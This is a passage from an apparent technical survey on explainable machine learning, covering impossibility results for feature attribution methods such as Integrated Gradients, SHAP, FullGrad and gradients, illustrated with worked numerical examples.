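$$R\big(\phi(f,x),x\big)=f(x)\quad\text{for all } f \text{ and } x.$$

In the version with a baseline, the rule $R$ may use both inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and the attributions at each, and must return $f(x)-f(x')$. Ordinary completeness is the case where $R$ adds up the entries of $\phi(f,x)$. The rule must use the attribution and be the same for every model. Otherwise $R$ could be $f$ itself, as another NeurIPS reviewer objected, and every attribution would count as complete.

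The short proof does not cover this notion, because $R$ can use $x$. For example, the gradient of $3x$ is 3 everywhere, and multiplying it by $x$ gives the output.

Their proof fixes the regions and considers all models that are linear on each of them. On one region, such a model has $d$ weights and a bias, or $d+1$ parameters. Under weak dependence the attribution is a function of these parameters, but it has only $d$ entries. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different sets of parameters, $(w,b)$ and $(w',b')$, must give the same attribution. The rule returns the same value for the same attribution and $x$, so $w^\top x+b=w'^\top x+b'$ throughout the region. Two linear functions that agree on an open region have the same weights and bias, which contradicts the two sets being different.

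The gradient does not include the bias, so models with the same gradients can have different outputs. For example, two continuous one-feature models can both be 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and change slope from 1 to 3, the first at $x=1$ and the second at $x=2$. Both have gradient 1 at the baseline and 3 at $x=3$, but their outputs at $x=3$ are 7 and 5. No rule that uses only these gradients can recover both outputs.

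The counting step needs an assumption that the paper does not state, because $d+1$ numbers can be encoded in $d$ without two sets of parameters sharing an attribution. With one feature, an "attribution" could interleave the decimal digits of the weight and the bias, so that 0.27 and 0.31 become 0.2371. The rule $R$ could then recover both numbers. This attribution has weak dependence and is complete in the broad sense, but it is worthless as an explanation. It is also very unstable. With the bias at 0.31, raising the weight from 0.2999 to 0.3 moves the result from about 0.239 to 0.330. By a classical theorem of topology, a continuous map from $d+1$ dimensions into $d$ must send two different points to the same place. The proof therefore works if the attribution varies continuously with the model's weights and biases, a mild requirement that the short proof does not need.

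Srinivas and Fleuret name two exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, every $b_i$ is zero and the output is $w_i^\top x$. If the input and the baseline lie in the same linear piece, as they always do for a linear model, the bias cancels and the difference in output is $w^\top(x-x')$. In both cases, the gradient has weak dependence and is complete in the broad sense. Neither allows weak dependence together with ordinary completeness, since $f(x)=x$ falls under both exceptions.

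The first exception can arise in practical models. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained well-known image classifiers without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 79.21 to 78.54 per cent for AlexNet, from 90.44 to 90.25 for VGG16, and from 92.56 to 91.12 for ResNet-50.

In such a network the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input, so IG with baseline zero equals the gradient times the input. Computing it takes one gradient calculation instead of the usual 20 to 300. IG still varies within a region, as the short proof shows it must, but dividing each entry by its feature's value gives the constant weight. One drawback is that the network always returns 0 for an all-zero input. Another is that a zero baseline gives little credit to features with values near zero, which can mislead.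 Hesse and colleagues advise checking first whether a given model can do without its biases.

### Three inputs in one region

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict by applying IG to a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this function is not continuous. Because of the jumps, IG is not even complete for this function. At $(4,2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, the IG entries sum to 9.5, while the output is 14.

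A continuous model avoids the problem. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)$ with

$$h_1(t)=\begin{cases}t & t\le1\\ 3t-2 & t>1\end{cases}\qquad h_2(t)=\begin{cases}3t & t\le1\\ t+2 & t>1.\end{cases}$$

It agrees with the original wherever both features are at most 1 or both exceed 1. Because the model is a sum of one-feature functions, IG with baseline $(0,0)$ attributes $h_i(x_i)-h_i(0)$ to each feature $i$.

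| Input | Output | IG | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,1.5)$ | 6 | $(2.5,3.5)$ | $(3,1)$ |
| $(2,2)$ | 8 | $(4,4)$ | $(3,1)$ |
| $(4,4)$ | 16 | $(10,6)$ | $(3,1)$ |

All three inputs lie in the same region, yet IG ranks the second feature higher at the first input, ties the two features at the second, and ranks the first feature higher at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counterintuitive. IG correctly accounts for the total, since raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1.5 added 3.5 to the output. But someone at $(1.5,1.5)$ who tries to increase the output by raising the feature with the larger attribution will raise $x_2$. Raising it by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the output, while raising $x_1$ by the same amount would add 1.5.

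The Shapley value gives the same numbers here. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method is complete and gives nothing to features the model never uses, it must attribute a one-feature model's whole change in output to that feature. If the method is also linear, as the Shapley value is, its attributions for $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to the ones in the table.

Completeness alone forces the attributions to change in size, but it does not force their ranking to reverse. For example, dividing the output in proportion to the slopes gives $(4.5,1.5)$, $(6,2)$ and $(12,4)$, which are complete and keep a 3 to 1 ratio throughout the region. This rule is not linear, because the credit for $h_1$ depends on the slope of $h_2$. The reversed ranking comes from requiring both completeness and linearity, which together also lead to a stronger conclusion about missed local behaviour.

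### The least change that completeness forces

The short proof has a quantitative form that holds for any model, piecewise linear or not. Take a complete method with a fixed baseline and subtract the completeness equations at two inputs $x$ and $y$. The baseline output cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_i\big[\phi_i(f,x)-\phi_i(f,y)\big]=f(x)-f(y).$$

A sum cannot exceed the sum of its terms' absolute values, so

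$$\sum_i\big|\phi_i(f,x)-\phi_i(f,y)\big|\;\ge\;|f(x)-f(y)| .$$

From $(2,2)$ to $(4,4)$ the IG entries change by 6 and 2, a total of 8, and the output also changes by 8. The two totals are equal whenever no entries change in opposite directions. If credit also shifts from one feature to another, the attribution changes by more than the output. Between $(4,4)$ and $(3,7)$ the output stays at 16, but IG goes from $(10,6)$ to $(7,9)$, a total change of 6.

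In Euclidean distance, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so where the model is differentiable, the local Lipschitz constant of a complete attribution is at least $\|\nabla f(x)\|/\sqrt d$. For the product model at $(1,1)$, this bound is $\sqrt2/\sqrt2=1$, and IG with baseline $(0,0)$ attains it exactly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 1 in the score can change the attribution by less than 0.003 if it is spread equally across all the pixel values.

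Software computes IG only approximately, so the attributions' sum can differ slightly from the true difference. If each sum is off by at most $\eta$, the floor drops by $2\eta$. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the size of this error for a variant of IG that follows causal paths between features and is also complete in theory.

Wang and Kong use the same identity in reverse, to infer properties of the prediction from the attributions. A classifier keeps its prediction as long as no rival class's total attribution rises, relative to the predicted class's total, by more than the current gap between the two classes' scores. They assume that the attributions are locally linear, which turns this into a condition on the attributions' derivatives.

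The floor does no harm in some uses. A lender who breaks a credit score down into points per feature wants the points to add up to the score, so if the score rises by 8, some of the points should change.

Completeness also requires very little change in the attributions when the output hardly changes, which is when users most want stability. For the two nearly identical dog photographs with very different gradient maps, completeness would have required a total change of only 0.0001. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues on IG and other methods also hardly changed the output. Completeness therefore does not explain that kind of fragility.

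The floor does matter to a user who reads attributions as sensitivities or compares two people. Two applicants in the same linear region would gain equally from the same improvement, but if their scores differ, a complete method must give them different attributions.

### Attributing to the biases as well

Since a vector with $d$ entries has no room for the bias, Srinivas and Fleuret give the bias its own entries. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, they prove that

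$$f(x)=\nabla_x f^\top x+\nabla_b f^\top b .$$

A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(kx)=kf(x)$ for $k>0$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ gives $f(x)=\nabla f(x)^\top x$. The same argument covers networks with biases if we treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The output then equals $\nabla_x f(x)^\top x$ plus a term $b\,\partial f/\partial b$ for each bias $b$. The full-gradient consists of the input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ and these bias terms.

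The continuous example is a small network of this kind, $x_1+3x_2+2\max(0,x_1-1)-2\max(0,x_2-1)$, with two biases of $-1$. When both features exceed 1, the full-gradient is $(3,1)$ for the features and $(-2,2)$ for the biases. Multiplying the slopes by the feature values and adding the bias terms gives the network's output, for example $3\cdot4+4-2+2=16$ at $(4,4)$ and $3\cdot1.5+1.5-2+2=6$ at $(1.5,1.5)$. The two slopes and two bias terms are the same at every input in the region, so weak dependence and broad completeness both hold.

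Ordinary completeness is still impossible, because the short proof works for a vector of any length. The four numbers sum to 4 throughout the region, while the output ranges from 6 to 16.

The user gains an exact description of the model for the whole region. The full-gradient also responds to every parameter that affects the output, whereas the gradient stays the same even after a large change in the last layer's bias. Biases can matter a good deal. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a model using only its bias term still correctly classified more than 30 per cent of test images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

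The full-gradient has considerable drawbacks, though. Its terms add up to the output itself, not to the output's difference from a baseline. For $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, it assigns the output of 1 entirely to the bias in the last layer and nothing to the input. This correctly describes the calculation, but it does not explain why the output is 1 here and 0 at $x=0$. It also gives a loan applicant nothing to act on, because an applicant cannot change a bias.

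Networks that compute the same function can also split the total among their biases differently. The function $h_1$ equals $t+2\max(0,t-1)$ and also $3t-2+2\max(0,1-t)$. At $t=0.5$, the first version gives its one bias a term of 0, and the second gives its two biases terms of $-2$ and 2. Only the total, $f(x)-w^\top x$, is the same for every network that computes the function. The gradient and that total, $d+1$ numbers in all, are enough for both properties. Listing a term for every bias also shows where in the network the biases act, but VGG-16 has more than 13,000 biases. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that such a list is useful as an explanation, since most applications need scores for the inputs. The reviewer also noted that earlier papers had already treated biases as inputs.

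*Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) instead attributes the bias to the input features. Its algorithm works backwards from the output and divides each layer's bias among that layer's inputs. The gradient and the features' shares of the bias together still determine the whole linear model. Adding each feature's share to $w_ix_i$ gives scores that sum to the output but again vary within the region.

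To produce an image, Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad map takes absolute values of the terms, rescales them and adds them up pixel by pixel. The map has one number per pixel, so, as they acknowledge, it also cannot be both complete and constant where the model is linear. It did better than IG, SmoothGrad and other methods at identifying unimportant pixels on ImageNet, and in a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network.

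The best way of combining the terms also depends on the test. In a test that deleted pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, FullGrad scored 8.26 with absolute values and 12.93 without them, while the gradient scored 11.92, though results varied widely between images. In another test, which blacked out the least important pixels of digits, absolute values helped, and IG did best.

Outside ReLU networks, the formula needs another term. Srinivas and Fleuret define an "implicit bias" as whatever the gradient does not account for, which makes the formula true by definition. For the product $x_1x_2$, multiplying each slope by its feature and adding the results gives $2x_1x_2$, so the implicit bias is $-x_1x_2$, which changes with the input.

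Transformers contain many such products. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove that if two parts of a network each satisfy the formula with ordinary biases, the terms for their product sum to twice the output and those for their quotient sum to zero. They restore the right sum by altering the gradient calculation, either halving the contribution of each factor or treating one factor as a constant. On a standard vision transformer, this raised the average score of a FullGrad variant in a deletion test from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for a random ranking. For the product at $(1,1)$, halving gives $(1/2,1/2)$ and holding $x_1$ constant gives $(0,1)$. These are the IG attributions for baselines $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and neither matches the true slopes, $(1,1)$.

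## Why complete and linear methods can miss local behaviour

In the previous section's two-feature example, IG gave the larger number to the feature with the smaller slope. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two models can respond in opposite ways to small changes in the input and still get identical attributions from every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. In the worst case, a user who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess how the model behaves near the input.

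### An attribution as evidence in a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. The user has a question about the model near $x$, such as whether a higher income raises the credit score, where "near" means that each feature stays within a distance $\delta$ of its value in $x$. The models for which the answer is no form a set $H_0$, and those for which it is yes form a set $H_1$. The user computes the attribution and applies a decision rule $h$, which turns the attribution into a probability of answering yes. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

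$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_1}h(\phi(f,x)).$$

Specificity is the probability of a correct no, and sensitivity the probability of a correct yes. In medicine these are averages over patients, but here each is a worst case over models. A rule that ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability $p$ has specificity $1-p$ and sensitivity $p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the method is complete and linear, and two assumptions about the baseline and the models hold, then no rule does better:

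$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)+\mathrm{Sens}(h)\le 1 .$$

To prove this, we only need to find one model in $H_0$ and one in $H_1$ with the same attribution $a$. The rule returns yes with probability $h(a)$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1-h(a)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(a)$.

### Two models with the same attribution

Take one feature, with input $x=0$, radius $\delta=0.2$ and baseline $-1$. The first model is $f(t)=t$. The second has slope $-1$ between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, and to the left of $-0.2$ it runs straight down to $-1$ at $t=-1$:

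$$g(t)=-t-2.5\max(0,-0.2-t).$$

Both models return 0 at the input and $-1$ at the baseline, so completeness requires the feature's attribution to be 1 in both. Yet raising the feature by 0.1 raises the output of $f$ by 0.1 and lowers the output of $g$ by 0.1. IG assigns 1 for $g$ because it averages a slope of 1.5 over four-fifths of the line from baseline to input and a slope of $-1$ over the rest.

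| Method | $f(t)=t$ | The bent model $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | $-1$ |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | 1 | $-0.94$ |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=1$ | 1 | 0.05 |
| IG and Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, and LIME with "off" meaning $-1$ | 1 | 1 |

SmoothGrad gives the right sign for $g$ when its noise is below about 0.79. With wider noise, it averages in so much of the rising part of the model that the sign flips.

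The obvious decision rule, which answers "the output increases" when the attribution is positive, is wrong about $g$ every time, so its specificity is 0. It is also wrong about $-g$, which increases near 0 but has attribution $-1$, so its sensitivity is 0 too, and random guessing would do better in the worst case.

### The premises and the general proof

With a random baseline $X'$, completeness makes the entries sum to $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X')]$. Linearity matters only for models that add up one-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Feature $j$ must then get whatever the method would give $f_j$ as a model on its own. The two conditions together leave no freedom on such models:

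$$\phi_j(f,x)=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\big[f_j(X'_j)\big].$$

The slope of $f_j$ at $x_j$ does not appear in this formula. It affects the attribution only through its effect on the outputs.

Assumption 1 is that each feature's baseline value has a positive probability of lying outside the neighbourhood. Assumption 2 is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave the same near $x$ but differently far from it. Piecewise-linear functions with a few pieces satisfy Assumption 2, and neural networks easily do.

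The following function shows what these assumptions achieve:

$$b_j(t)=\max(0,|t-x_j|-\delta).$$

The function $b_j$ is zero throughout the neighbourhood and rises on both sides, and a network can compute it with two ReLUs. By Assumption 1, its average $m_j$ over the baseline is positive. Adding $c\,b_j$ to a model therefore changes nothing near $x$ but lowers feature $j$'s attribution by $c\,m_j$. Since $c$ can be any number, the attribution can take any value. For models that aren't sums of one-feature functions, the same step works if the method is linear for all models, as IG is.

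This gives a companion theorem, stronger than the bound on tests, that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. In the one-feature setting, $5t+6.25\,b(t)$ has slope 5 near 0 and attribution 0, while $-125\,b(t)$ is flat near 0 and has attribution 100. A model that adds the first function of one feature to the second function of another has local slopes $(5,0)$ and attributions $(0,100)$. A user who relied on these attributions would be wrong to drop the first feature as unimportant or to tell an applicant to change the second.

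### What each premise contributes

The gradient, which is linear but not complete, distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but not every incomplete method does. For example, IG multiplied by $1/2$ is not complete, and it still assigns $1/2$ to both models. The proof uses completeness only on sums of one-feature functions. Occlusion and the Banzhaf value are not complete in general, but on such sums they give each feature its exact share of the change from the baseline, so the bound applies to them too.

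With a single feature, linearity is unnecessary, because completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(x)-f(x')$. With two or more, the feature-by-feature form of linearity is essential. Consider the method

$$\phi(f,x)=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\; f(x)-f(x')-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\Big).$$

It is complete, and the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Its first entry is also the exact local slope, so the theorem does not apply to it. However, it gives credit to features the model never uses. For example, it returns $(1,2)$ for $f(x)=x_1$ at $(3,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Conditional SHAP can also give credit to an unused feature when features depend on one another, so this proof does not directly cover it. The previous section's rule, which divides the total in proportion to the slopes, is a more sensible way to give up linearity.

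Without Assumption 1, the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. If it is at $-0.1$, the attributions are 0.1 for $f$ and $-0.1$ for $g$, which have the correct signs. But even a small probability of a distant baseline makes the theorem hold again. If the baseline is $-0.1$ in 99 per cent of draws and $-1$ in the rest, a model with slope $-1$ near 0 can still match the attribution of $f$ if its slope to the left of the neighbourhood is about 26 instead of 1.5. Moving the baseline close to the input also means that it no longer represents the absence of the feature.

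Assumption 2 fails for linear models, where the attribution divided by the distance from the baseline is exactly the slope. For models that are restricted but not linear, the attribution gives some information about local behaviour. Suppose the user knows that the slope never exceeds $K$ in size. The output can then rise by at most $0.8K$ between $-1$ and $-0.2$, so an attribution above $0.8K$ proves that the output also rises between $-0.2$ and 0. Since the attribution cannot exceed $K$, only values between $0.8K$ and $K$ prove this. A smaller neighbourhood narrows that range.

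### The theorem does not make the axioms inconsistent

IG and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the two conditions are compatible. Yet *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

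The theorem is about what follows from completeness and linearity. The two axioms are compatible with each other, but become inconsistent if we also require the attribution to reveal the model's local behaviour for every model in a rich class. Dropping one axiom may not help, since halving every integrated gradients (IG) attribution violates completeness but reveals no more about local behaviour. It is more useful to ask first whether the task depends on local behaviour. If the task is to break a score down into points that add up, both axioms can be kept.

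### Changes to the model far from the input

The companion theorem also concerns robustness to changes in the model. Adding different multiples of $b(t)$ to the model $-t$ produces models that all have slope $-1$ and the same outputs between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, but the attribution at 0 can move from $-1$ to 100 or to any other number.

This does not conflict with the bound by Lin and colleagues on how much an attribution can change between two models, because their bound depends on the largest difference between the models' outputs at any input. To raise the attribution from $-1$ to 100, the output at the baseline has to fall from 1 to $-100$. Only a large change in the output can have this effect, but it can occur solely at inputs that never appear in the data. A black baseline image may be unlike anything a network saw in training, in which case training does little to constrain the output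 there.

A certificate of robustness to input changes would not reveal the problem. Near 0, the attribution for the bent model $g$ is $1-t$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same as for $f$. The attribution is therefore equally stable for both models, but for $g$ it has the wrong sign if read as a slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues remark that complete and linear methods cannot be even close to weakly dependent. All the models in this family have weight $-1$ and bias 0 near the input, so a weakly dependent method would give them all the same attribution, but a complete and linear method can give them attributions of any value. This conflict arises at a fixed input, unlike the one in the previous section.

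### Where the gradient succeeds, and where it fails

The gradient can show the direction of a feature's effect if the neighbourhood is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by choosing the radius $\delta$ after fixing the model. For one radius to work for a whole class of models, the class needs a limit on curvature. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $H$, a slope with magnitude greater than $H\delta$ at the input cannot change sign within distance $\delta$, so the gradient gives the correct direction throughout the neighbourhood.

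Without such a limit, the gradient has the same worst case as IG. The model $-t+0.02\sin(100t)$ has slope 1 at 0, as does $f(t)=t$, but raising $t$ from 0 to 0.2 lowers its output by 0.18. Any rule based on the gradient treats the two models the same, so when it is used to decide whether a step of 0.2 raises the output, its specificity and sensitivity again add up to at most 1. IG with baseline $-1$ gives the model with the sine term an attribution of $-1.01$, which has the right sign. The gradient's advantage over complete and linear methods therefore depends on the neighbourhood being small relative to the scale on which the slope changes.

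### Beyond the worst case

One objection is that training may never produce models like $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues first respond with an average-case result, which shows that the attribution for a random model has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. Their proof assumes that the features have mean zero.

A simple random model suggests how often an attribution can have the opposite sign to the local slope. The input is 0, the baseline is $-1$, and the neighbourhood of the input covers a fifth of the distance between them. The slope in the neighbourhood and the slope over the remaining distance are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The attribution is then 0.2 times the near slope plus 0.8 times the far slope, and it has the opposite sign to the near slope 42 per cent of the time. This figure would be 25 per cent if the two stretches were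 equally long, and it approaches 50 per cent as the neighbourhood shrinks. Slopes in trained models are unlikely to be independent, and a feature that raises the output nearly everywhere would rarely produce this disagreement. The calculation shows only that such disagreements need not be rare when a model's near and far slopes are largely unrelated.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* tests this on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. It plots the results as ROC curves, which show how sensitivity trades off against specificity as the user moves the threshold for answering yes. Random guessing gives the diagonal. The gradient and LIME sometimes did better than that on tabular data, but every method stayed close to chance on images.

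These results weaken the objection, since the attributions also failed on trained networks. They do not fully support the theorem's explanation, because the gradient, which isn't complete, failed on images too. Something other than completeness and linearity must contribute there. One possible cause is that slopes change quickly within the neighbourhood, since Smilkov and colleagues observed jitter in image gradients.

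### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from this that once the user has stated a precise question about the model, querying the model repeatedly can answer it, often better than an attribution can. For the two example models, the outputs at inputs 0 and 0.2 are enough. Between these inputs, the output of $f$ rises from 0 to 0.2 and the output of $g$ falls from 0 to $-0.2$.

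Some questions need many more queries, such as whether any change within the neighbourhood raises the output above a threshold. The brute-force test draws random inputs from the neighbourhood and checks the largest output among them. It misses a peak if none of the inputs lands close enough to it. If a fraction $p$ of the neighbourhood lies above the threshold, then $n$ random inputs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. A miss probability of at most $\alpha$ therefore requires no more than

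$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

queries, rounded up.

Suppose the neighbourhood has radius 0.2, and the outputs stay above the threshold as long as each feature is within 0.02 of its value at the peak. With one feature, each query has probability $p=0.1$ of landing in this region, and 30 queries are enough to find the peak with 95 per cent confidence. With four features, $p=0.0001$, and the number rises to about 30,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate 20,000 queries for their own example, assuming that the peak is not at the edge of the neighbourhood. If the peak were in a corner in the four-feature case, only a sixteenth of the region around it would lie inside the neighbourhood, so the test would need 16 times as many queries.

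Running twenty thousand queries takes little compute for a small model on tabular data. For images, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this kind of search is infeasible unless the user limits it to a few directions. The test also requires access to the model, which an auditor may have but a loan applicant usually lacks. An applicant who receives only a single attribution vector cannot check what it implies about small changes to the input.

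### Whether SHAP answers a different question

A second objection is that the theorem does not reveal a flaw in SHAP, because SHAP was never meant to describe local behaviour. Its entries are shares of the difference between the output and its average, and those shares are in fact equal for $f$ and $g$.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes an explanation as a statistic of a function, because it reduces a complicated object to a few numbers, as a mean does for a dataset. A statistic has an interpretation only if someone has made clear which intuitive question it answers. A counterfactual, an input with a different label, meets this standard because it shows what would have to change for a different prediction. Feature attributions are meant to show which features are important, but the methods give such different results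 that they cannot all be formalising the same idea. Bordt and colleagues compare the likely outcome with that of p-values, which people have misread for decades even though a correct interpretation exists.

The objection is mathematically correct, but it means that whoever presents SHAP values needs to label them as dividing up a total. A user who wants to know the effect of a small change needs a different statistic.

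In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar makes a practical case for SHAP. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its value, minus the average effect, so plotting SHAP values against the feature reproduces the slope. For additive models, the plot reproduces the fitted curve. Molnar concludes that people should use imperfect methods as long as they bring a net benefit.

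His plots also show a limit of the theorem, which concerns a single attribution. From input 0 to input 0.2, the SHAP value falls from 1 to 0.8 for the bent model and rises from 1 to 1.2 for $f$. Comparing SHAP values at two nearby inputs therefore shows correctly whether the output rises or falls. With one feature, however, completeness makes the difference between two SHAP values equal to the difference between the two outputs, so the user could learn the same from two model queries without SHAP. The plot is more useful for an additive model with several features, because it separates their curves. When features interact, the difference between two SHAP values mixes the feature's local effect with its effect at the distant inputs that SHAP also queries.

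### Explanations that rule nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader negative result that does not depend on completeness or linearity. The paper, earlier titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examines what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself.

The user starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that could be in use. The prediction at $x_0$ narrows it to the models that agree with $f$ there, and the explanation narrows it again:

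$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad
\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \phi(g,x_0)=\phi(f,x_0)\}.$$

We then draw a random sample of $n$ other inputs and list the combinations of outputs that the models in each set can produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the second list is shorter than the first. If the lists are the same for almost every sample of every size, the explanation is uninformative, because it doesn't narrow down what the model might predict on other inputs.

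A user can rule out some models from an attribution and still learn nothing about how the model behaves at other inputs. The gradient of a decision tree is zero wherever it exists, so a zero gradient at $x_0$ rules out only the trees with a split exactly at $x_0$. For any finite sample, moving that split slightly gives a tree that makes the same predictions on the sample and is not ruled out.

The gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and also for the class of all polynomials. Limiting the size of the slope doesn't help if the slope can still change arbitrarily fast. To prove this, one can take any model with the right prediction at $x_0$ and alter it to have whatever gradient the user saw, within a region around $x_0$ so small that it contains none of the sampled inputs. The same argument works even for the class of linear functions with tiny differentiable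 wiggles added.

The gradient becomes informative once its rate of change has a known limit. Suppose the model returns 0 at $x_0=0$, its slope never exceeds 5 in size, and the slope changes at a rate of at most 2. From the prediction alone, the output at 0.1 could be anywhere between about $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A reported slope of 1 narrows this to between 0.09 and 0.11. If the slope could change at a rate of 2,000, the range would only shrink to between about $-0.49$ and $0.50$. The gradient would still be informative, because it restricts the outputs very close to 0, but it would be of little use. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient. They also show that a guarantee that the gradient is stable around $x_0$ is enough, so the user does not need a limit on the whole model.

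SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses outputs far from $x_0$. Its interventional version depends only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. When the features have a continuous distribution, a random sample almost surely contains no such input. A deep enough decision tree can enclose each sampled input in a tiny region, predict anything there, and still produce the required SHAP values through its outputs elsewhere.

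SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose one-feature functions are decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP seems to work best on additive models, since it returns each feature's own contribution exactly. However, the contribution at one value does not constrain the contribution at the next if the tree can split between them. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Such a tree can produce only a limited number of different outputs, and once a sample contains all of them, the SHAP values can no longer vary freely.

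The theorem does not hold in an extreme case, at least for ordinary trees, whose regions all have some volume. Günther and colleagues consider outputs between $-1$ and 1. A tree that returns 1 everywhere has SHAP values of 0. By completeness, the user can then infer that the average output is 1. Since 1 is also the maximum, the output must be 1 almost everywhere. An average strictly between $-1$ and 1 does not determine the outputs on any finite sample.

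The negative results still hold when the user receives predictions and explanations for any finite number of inputs, because changing the tree or function in an arbitrarily small part of the input space is enough to make it match each explanation. A counterfactual does help if the user knows that it is the closest input to $x_0$ with a different label, since every closer input must then have the same label as $x_0$, however complex the model is. In practice, the search methods that produce counterfactuals are not guaranteed to find the closest one.

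In their impossibility result, Bilodeau and colleagues find a weakness of complete and linear methods that the gradient avoids in a small enough neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues find that the gradient also fails over a rich class of models when nothing else is known about the model. Avoiding this failure requires more knowledge about the model, which a provider could supply with the explanation, for example as a bound on curvature or on the depth of a tree.

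Their criterion is strict because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. An engineer who thinks sudden ripples near $x_0$ are unlikely can learn something from a gradient even if it doesn't rule those ripples out. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also regard uninformative explanations as acceptable for debugging and exploration, where a wrong guess does little harm, but not for legal or medical uses. A doctor may read a SHAP value as a sign of what would happen to the patient if someone changed that feature, which is a claim about the model at other inputs. Under an earlier version of their definition, an explanation was informative if it reduced the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its models can fit random labels. The positive results also hold under that definition.

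### Zero attributions at every data point

Averages of many SHAP values are a common guide to which features a model needs. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can matter even if its SHAP value is zero at every input in the data. They found an example by computer, with data on a ring. A smaller example has four equally likely data points, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the model

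$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

The outputs are 1, $-1$, 0 and 0. The first two points differ only in $x_1$, so the model uses this feature. Its interventional SHAP value at $(1,0)$ is the average of its contributions over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, $x_2$ is still random and $x_2^2$ averages $1/2$, so the average output moves from 0 to $1-4\cdot\frac12=-1$. If $x_2$ is added first, it is fixed at 0, and adding $x_1$ then moves the average output from 0 to 1. The two contributions, $-1$ and 1, cancel. They also cancel at $(-1,0)$, and both are 0 at the other two points, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 at all four points. Completeness then assigns the whole output to $x_2$, which gets 1 at $(1,0)$ and $-1$ at $(-1,0)$, although $x_2=0$ at both.

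The cancellation depends on the model's outputs at inputs that never occur in the data, such as $(1,1)$, where the model returns $-3$. Like the outputs in the distant part of the bent model, these can take whatever values hide the model's behaviour on the data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repair the practice by also computing SHAP values at the combinations that never occur. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every possible combination of feature values from the data exactly when the model ignores that feature on all those combinations. In the example, the SHAP value for $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ is $-2$, which shows that the model depends on $x_1$. A user can generate such combinations by shuffling each column of the data table separately. If the average size of a feature's SHAP values on the shuffled table is small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions on that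 table. They prove this for the output of KernelSHAP, whether or not it approximates the true Shapley values well.

This is consistent with the result that finitely many explanations remain uninformative, because the exact guarantee requires SHAP values at every combination of feature values, and the approximate one bounds an average effect rather than the output at particular inputs. The test is also cautious. A feature that influences the model only on combinations that never occur will fail it, even though the user could safely drop that feature for real data.

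## Continuity in Shapley and path methods

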